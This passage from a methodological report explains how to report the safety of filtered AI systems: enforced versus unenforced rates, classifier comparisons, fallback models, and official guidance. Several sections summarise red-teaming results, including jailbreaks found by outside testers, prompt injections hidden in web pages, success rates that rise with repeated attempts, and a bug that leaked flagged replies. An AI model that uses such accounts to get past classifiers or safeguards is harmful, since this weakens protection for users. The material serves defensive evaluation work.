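The results also depended on the threshold for counting an answer as harmful. The researchers compared each answer with one from a helpful-only model. When an answer needed only half as much detail as the helpful-only model's to count as harmful, nine of the 113 submitted reports contained harmful answers to more than six of the ten questions. When it needed a similar level of detail, no report contained harmful answers to more than five. Some of the highest scores were also inflated because the grading gave long answers credit for technical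 detail that was not very useful. A safety report should state the threshold for harm, since moving it can change the result as much as changing the filter.

The safety rate of a service has to be measured on the text that users receive. One attacker seemed at first to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the replies, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. An evaluator who read only the classifier's verdicts would have recorded the replies as blocked.

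### Comparing one classifier with the next

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four generations of these classifiers. The exchange classifier reads each reply together with the request. The two-stage version screens everything with a classifier that uses little compute, then checks whatever looks suspicious with one that uses more. In the production version, the first stage is a test of the model's internal activity that uses very little compute.

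People again tried to break each system. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Computing cost of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
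| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest improvement is in the compute required. The percentages in the last column are relative to the compute used by the previous generation of classifiers, so they can't be compared with the 23.7% in the earlier paper, which is relative to the compute used to run the model.

The evidence on refusals is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be a sevenfold improvement. But their own version of the last-generation system refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the production one. The 0.38% also measured something different, the increase in refusals across conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of individual queries the system would refuse.

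The production system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. The result is consistent with a real improvement, but the counts are too small to establish one.

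The comparison has no row for a model without classifiers, so it shows which filter did better but not how many attacks each one stopped. Readers also need to check which stage a "flag rate" describes, because the production system's first stage flagged about 5.5% of traffic for a closer look, roughly 110 times the share the whole system refused.

The 0.05% came from a shadow deployment, in which the classifier runs on real traffic without affecting the answers. This is a good way to measure refusals before launch. It also leaves unfiltered replies, and people could grade a random sample of them to see how many of the would-be refusals were mistakes.

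### One model with two names

Anthropic's names for its 2026 models help readers tell whether a result includes the filter. In the June system card, results for Mythos 5 generally describe the model without deployment safeguards, while results for Fable 5 describe it with its classifiers and fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, again gives separate names to two versions of one model that have different levels of safeguards.

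The June card also separates Fable 5 on the API from Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude app. The app adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation.

| Measure | Mythos 5, API | Fable 5, API | Fable 5, Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 97.09% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Appropriate handling of long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 54% | 58% | 96% |
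| Malicious coding requests refused | 90.25% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 88.4% | Not reported | Not reported |

In the first row, the two API results are within each other's margin of error, so Fable 5's extra classifiers made no measurable difference. This isn't surprising, because the test covers 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, while the new classifiers concentrate on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. A classifier can work very well on its own subject and barely change the overall safety rate.

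The app's system prompt had a larger effect. It roughly halved the share of harmful responses, from 3.06% to 1.49%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0.01% to 0.49%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many harmless requests on sensitive subjects the app receives for each harmful one. At ten to one, the prompt causes about three wrong refusals for every harmful response it prevents.

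The gap in the third row is much wider. A developer who read that Fable 5 handled 96% of conversations about suicide appropriately, then used the API without similar instructions, would get a system that scored 58%. Both tests were small, with margins of error of 6 and 14 percentage points, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Anthropic advises developers to add comparable safeguards.

Anthropic didn't report results for Fable 5 on its cybersecurity tests because the classifiers triggered so consistently that Opus 4.8 did the work. Anthropic considers Fable 5's performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, which produced a working exploit in 8.8% of trials on the Firefox test. The model underlying Fable 5 could therefore score 88.4% with its safeguards off and about 9% with the fallback on.

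On ExploitBench, another test of this kind, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns. Even with a flag rate this high, the model can do some harm before the classifier stops it, so for long tasks a report should also state how far the model had got by then.

### Safeguards can reverse a ranking

The name Mythos 5 doesn't always mean that every safeguard was off. The same card tests it with and without protection against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Professional testers prepared attacks for 129 situations in which a model used a web browser. These are the shares of attack attempts that succeeded, with each model using extended reasoning:

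| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards in use | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

Mythos Preview was far more resistant than Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but less resistant with the safeguards in use at the time. A developer who builds a product with its own protection needs the first column, and a customer of Anthropic's browser tools needs the second.

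The third column needs more caution. Anthropic developed the updated safeguards in response to the earlier results and had not yet deployed them when it published the card, so the second column still described what customers were getting. The zero for Mythos 5 also comes from only 129 situations. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar situations, and more if Anthropic used the same attacks to design the update.

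Whether a safeguard seems to help can depend on whether a report counts attempts or situations. In a test on coding tasks, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts without safeguards and 0.41% with them, but the number of situations with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Anthropic found that this increase was compatible with chance, and the small drop in the rate per attempt probably is too.

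### Classifiers change after release

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of questions that triggered it "sometimes comically" broad. On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower version, which reduced biology-related fallbacks across the company's products by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

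After a cut of that size, an undated fallback rate for biology could be wrong by a factor of nearly seven. Benchmark scores from around launch, such as Fable 5's strict score on GPQA Diamond, may also be out of date. Blended scores could change even on questions that both versions block, because the fallback model is now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

The 85% is a reduction in fallbacks, not in mistakes. A classifier that never triggered would reduce fallbacks by 100%. To show that the new version is better, Anthropic would also have to publish the share of harmful requests each version missed. It says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and on research that could be misused, but it gives no miss rate for either version.

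People asking about lab results or studying biology at school should see far fewer fallbacks. But Fable 5 still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professionals in those fields may see little change.

Safeguards can change within days. Anthropic released the system card on June 9 and revised it on June 11, partly because it had changed the safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models. The card describes its Fable 5 safety results as a snapshot from early June. A rate for a filtered model needs a similar label, such as "Claude Fable 5 with the biology classifier of August 7, 2026, and fallback to Opus 5".

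### What outside testers had access to

An outside test can measure a model's abilities or the strength of its safeguards, and each measurement needs a different version of the system. If a tester reports that a model couldn't help with a cyberattack, the model may lack the skill, or a classifier may have blocked the attempt.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, made clear in its two statements for the June card which system it used for each kind of test. It tested hacking ability on early versions of Mythos 5 and safeguards on the final launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity protection. According to the card, other testers mostly attacked Opus 4.8 protected by safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

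The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, recorded what access companies gave outside testers to models released in 2025. Much of the information comes from the companies' answers to a survey.

| Model | Access for outside testers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Normal filters, filters disabled, and a helpful-only or base model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Filters disabled |
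| Grok-4 (xAI) | Helpful-only or base model without filters |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | Helpful-only or base model without filters |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Versions from before release; filter setting not listed |
| Llama 4 (Meta), R1 (DeepSeek), Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | Not mentioned |

Most entries that mention filters give only the highest level of access that testers had, so some testers may have had less. The GPT-5 entry lists more than one level but doesn't match each level to a tester. To interpret a particular result, a reader still has to find the level of access in that tester's own report.

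The European Union's code of practice for AI companies asks signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access, including to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. That version is the right one for finding out what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but evaluators can't use it to measure how well those safeguards work.

### Attackers who can try again

A rate measured on a fixed set of prompts doesn't put an upper limit on how often a determined attacker will succeed, because the attacker can try many times, learn from each failure and reuse whatever works. The same is true of Redwood Research's miss rate on ordinary stories.

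Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. Gray Swan, a security company, tested three Claude models against prompt injections that had already worked on several models. With one attempt, the chance of success was 0.1% for all three. With 100 attempts, it was 4.8% for Mythos 5, 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. A report that gave only the single-attempt figure would make the models look equally safe.

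Safety against attackers who adapt is harder to express as a percentage. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, both directly and with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. AISI's experts, testing the launch version of the same safeguards, developed a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to individual questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a harmful task, though not reliably through a long one. AISI called these results interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreaks took.

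Both results can be correct, because the 0% applies to known methods and AISI was looking for a new one. Once an attacker has a method that works, the number of earlier failures hardly matters. In a public contest on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. Reporting this as a 0.002% failure rate would be misleading, because whoever found those two methods might be able to reuse them.

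For this kind of risk, the time and skill needed to find the first success are more informative. The one serious vulnerability that Cunningham and colleagues found in their production system took 30 hours to discover. Anthropic expects Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be perfectly robust.

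## Write the report: table, wording and checklist

Readers need to know a filtered system's settings to interpret its rates, so the two tables below give both for the earlier audit. That audit covered one month, with 100,000 attempts and 88,700 released outputs. We also assume that the system received 88,828 requests and that a second model answered the 128 for which the filter rejected all three attempts.

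| Entry | Result | What it's for |
|---|---|---|
| Unenforced rate | 90.0% (89.4% to 90.5%) | Predicting how the model would do without this filter |
| Enforced rate | 99.4% (98.7% to 99.8%) | Deciding how far to trust an answer |
| Delivery rate | 99.86% (88,700 requests) | Seeing how often the named model answers |
| Requests with at least one rejection | 11.3% (10,038 requests) | Seeing how often the filter steps in |
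| Mean attempts per request | 1.13 | Estimating cost and delay |
| Miss rate | 5.3% (2% to 11%) | Predicting what the filter would let through from a worse generator |
| False-rejection rate | 2.0% (1.6% to 2.4%) | Seeing how much good output the filter discards |
| Fallback share | 0.14% (128 requests) | Seeing how much of the work another model did |

The percentage ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

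| Setting | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Model A, version 3, temperature 0.7 | Sampling settings can change the unenforced rate |
| Filter | Classifier B, version 2.1, reads finished replies only | A new version has different error rates |
| Attempt limit | 3, with the same prompt each time | A higher limit answers more of the hard requests |
| After the last rejection | Model C answers | Otherwise Model A may get credit for Model C's work |
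| Independent check | Two people who couldn't see the filter's verdicts, with a third to settle disagreements | The filter can't find its own misses |
| Sample | 1,000 released and 500 rejected outputs, drawn at random | The intervals depend on it |
| Date | September 1–30, 2026 | Providers change models and filters |

The first table leaves out the filter pass rate among released outputs, which is 100% by construction.

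The unenforced rate here comes from a sample of all attempts, including retries. This is acceptable only because the filter rejected the same share, 11.3%, in every round (10,038 requests in the first, 1,134 in the second and 128 in the third). If the share had risen from round to round, the rate would have to come from first attempts alone.

Readers can also use some of the entries to check the others. A violation rate of 10.0% and a miss rate of 5.3% mean that about 0.53% of attempts end in a released violation. Dividing this by the 88.7% of attempts that the filter accepts gives 0.6%, which matches the enforced rate. If the figures in a published table are inconsistent, the author may have made a mistake or mixed results from two versions of the system.

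The graders didn't look at the 128 answers from the second model. This hardly matters here, because the service as a whole would still have met the requirement on 99.3% of requests even if all 128 had been violations. If 10% of requests had fallen back to the second model, the author would have had to audit those answers too.

### A minimum version for outsiders

An evaluator who can't see inside the system can fill in a shorter table. This one uses the earlier example of a service that answered 900 of 1,000 requests, with violations in 9 of the answers:

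| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| System tested | Chatbot X through its public API, with the provider's filters on |
| Requests and date | 1,000 different prompts, one request each, September 2026 |
| Answered by the named model | 90.0% |
| Blocked or refused | 10.0% |
| Answered by a fallback model | None reported by the service |
| Enforced rate | 99.0% (98.1% to 99.5%), graded by two people |
| Unenforced rate | Not measured; between 89.1% and 99.1% on these prompts if the service makes one attempt per request |

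The last row should stay in the table even if the evaluator can't calculate the bounds. If the report doesn't mention an unenforced rate, a reader may assume there was no filter. Writing "not measured" shows that the 99.0% is the rate for the whole service. If the service doesn't identify which model wrote each answer, the evaluator should also replace "the named model" with "the service".

### Sentences for three kinds of claim

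A claim about the model leaves the filter out:

> Before filtering, 90.0% of Model A's outputs met the requirement (95% confidence interval 89.4% to 90.5%).

A claim about the system names the filter and the attempt limit, and gives the delivery rate along with the enforced rate:

> With filter version 2.1 and up to three attempts, Model A answered 99.9% of requests. Human graders found that 99.4% of its answers met the requirement (98.7% to 99.8%).

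A claim about a guarantee needs a reason and a list of exceptions:

> Every completed reply follows the JSON schema because the software removes any token that would break it. The guarantee doesn't cover refusals, replies that reach the token limit, or wrong values that fit the schema.

If the only evidence for a guarantee is a test that found no violations, the author should report the test result instead of the guarantee, for example: "We found no violations in 2,000 independent outputs, so the violation rate on requests like these is probably below 0.15%."

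### Three faulty sentences

In the running example, writing "The model is 100% compliant" would credit the model with the filter's work and treat the filter's approval as proof of compliance. A better version is: "All 88,700 released outputs passed the filter. In a random sample, human graders found that 99.4% met the requirement, compared with an estimated 90.0% of the model's outputs before filtering."

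The sentence "GCPN and MolecularRNN (100% valid) outperform GraphNVP (42.6%)" compares filtered figures with an unfiltered one, because only GraphNVP, of these three molecule generators, ran without a bond check. Without checks, the ranking changes: "With no bond checks, validity was 65% for MolecularRNN, 42.6% for GraphNVP and 20% for GCPN. With their checks on, MolecularRNN and GCPN both reached 100%." If an author has only the filtered figure for one program and only the unfiltered figure for another, the two figures belong in separate tables, without a ranking.

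The sentence "The chatbot is safe on 98% of harmful requests" leaves out how often the chatbot refuses. If the evaluator had also sent harmless requests, the report could say: "Of 1,000 harmful requests, the classifier blocked 900, and the chatbot gave harmful answers to 20 of the other 100. The system also refused 30 of 1,000 harmless requests on the same subjects."

AI companies have begun to recommend reporting both harm and excessive refusal. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation partly by whether a response makes harm more or less likely, which a count of refusals doesn't measure. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and so could score well on a refusal test without ever directing anyone to help. Anthropic's *What we look for in a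 wellbeing evaluation* recommends that independent researchers who study users' wellbeing count both harm and excessive refusal as failures.

### What official guidance asks for

The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have each published guidance that bears on these reports. All three texts are voluntary.

The European Commission (2025) published the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", but not AI systems. Even so, companies that sign it recognize the importance of continuously assessing whether their risk mitigations work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must submit a report on the model before release and update it as risks change. The report covers mitigations, the model's behavior and external evaluations,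 so it could easily include one rate with filters and one without. Outside evaluators could measure the rate without filters on the least restricted version of the model, which the Code already asks companies to give them.

In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led that chapter's drafting call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Signing has a legal benefit, though, because regulators will treat adherence to the Code as evidence that a company complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

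The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a guide called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the guide covers both language models and AI agent systems, and that one of its three sections is about analyzing and reporting results. The draft focuses on measuring what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to other behavior. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French-language security blog, reports that the draft stresses recording settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. It also mentions fixed budgets, such as 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output. A budget matters a great deal for a system that retries, because rejected attempts also use tokens.

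NIST released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31, but no final version appears to be public yet. NIST has since moved on to other kinds of test. In November it published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February 22. SI stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using AI.

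The UK guidance deals most directly with filters. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for developers whose models people might misuse:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they should stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outside testers either collecting or assessing some of it.
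4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

The second step distinguishes three kinds of safeguards. System safeguards stop people already using the service from getting harmful outputs, access safeguards keep some people off the service, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. A safety report needs to make the same distinction, because if testers used accounts that had already passed an identity check, their success rate describes only the remaining safeguards. The report also has to state whether they tested all the safeguards together or individual ones.

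The institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that developers needn't share them with everyone. It recommends showing the final justification to relevant third parties and sees value in publishing it, with parts removed if necessary. The institute expects to update these recommendations. It has published an example of the kind of argument it wants, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

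An author reporting on a filtered system may need more than one guide. In July, the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) published an international network's advice on automated evaluations. The advice leaves out all safeguard testing, even automated tests of refusals. Someone who followed only that advice could document a benchmark run well but would have no guidance on testing the filter.

### Objections to publishing both rates

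Anything written for customers should give the enforced rate first, because customers receive only released outputs. The unenforced rate is still worth publishing because other developers may use the same model with different safeguards, as happens when they build on Fable 5's API instead of using the Claude app. It also shows how much a service depends on its filter. In the running example, a day without the filter would release about 300 violations, compared with about 18 on a normal day. A service with the same enforced rate but a better generator would release far fewer violations if a software fault disabled its filter.

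A second objection is that filter-off results might help attackers. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the trade group Software & Information Industry Association, raised a similar concern about an earlier NIST draft, AI 800-1. They argued that detailed information about a model's safeguards could give malicious actors "a roadmap for exploitation". A single overall rate reveals far less than such detail. Anthropic has already published the share of browser attacks that succeed against several of its models without safeguards.

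Still, some figures are more useful to an attacker than others. A miss rate for each subject would show where the filter is weakest, and examples of missed outputs could serve as ready-made attacks. A company can publish the overall rates and give the rest to evaluators in confidence. If even the overall rate is too sensitive, for instance in a test on biological weapons, the company can say that it measured the rate and is withholding it, and name the outside body that has seen it.

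Running a filter-off test carries a risk whether or not anyone publishes the result. Ryan reports that Anthropic has hardened its test environments after its own incidents and temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. That is a good reason to isolate filter-off tests of agents, but it has little bearing on tests in which a model only writes text, without tools.

The third objection is that filters change so often that any published figure will soon be out of date. This is true of the enforced rate, and Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier shows how quickly a fallback rate can change. But the unenforced rate stays accurate for longer because changing the filter alone doesn't affect it.

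The auditor can update the other figures without a new round of grading by running the new filter on the 1,500 graded outputs and weighting the results by the size of the group each output came from. Suppose the new version's miss rate and false-rejection rate are both 3%. The formula for requests that are all alike then predicts an enforced rate of 99.7%, with the filter rejecting 12.4% of attempts instead of 11.3%. Reusing the graded outputs works for a filter that reads only finished outputs, provided that the generator hasn't changed and nobody used the stored outputs to tune the new filter. A small fresh audit would show whether the prediction holds.

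### When one rate is enough

A report needs only one rate if the system has no filter, because the enforced and unenforced rates are then the same. A study of training methods that compares generators with every filter off also needs only the unenforced rate. Whoever builds a product from the model can report the enforced rate.

The enforced rate is also enough for customers who always use a complete format checker, as long as the report includes the exceptions and the delivery rate.

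Reporting both rates may also be unnecessary if the filter rarely rejects anything. If it rejects 0.1% of first attempts, the enforced and unenforced rates can't differ by more than about 0.2 percentage points, even with retries. An author whose margin of error is half a point can report one rate and the share of first attempts rejected. This doesn't work for very rare violations. If the released violation rate is 0.003%, as in Redwood Research's experiment, a difference of 0.2 points would be more than 60 times the rate itself.

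### Checklist

Before publishing a rate for a system that filters its outputs:

- Name the generator and every filter that was on, including any that the provider runs, with versions and dates.
- Give the attempt limit, and explain whether a retry repeats the prompt or adds an error message.
- Write down what the system does after the last rejection.
- Give the denominator of every rate.
- Count refusals, blocks, timeouts and fallback answers separately.
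- Report the unenforced rate, or write "not measured".
- Grade released outputs with a check that the filter didn't use, and give that check's own error rates if they're known.
- Attach an interval to every estimate. If the audit found no violations, give the upper bound.
- Rank systems only under the same conditions, with filters on for all of them or off for all of them.
- Pair any safety rate with the share of harmless requests that the system refused.
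- Use the word "guarantee" only for a formal rule, and list the exceptions next to it.
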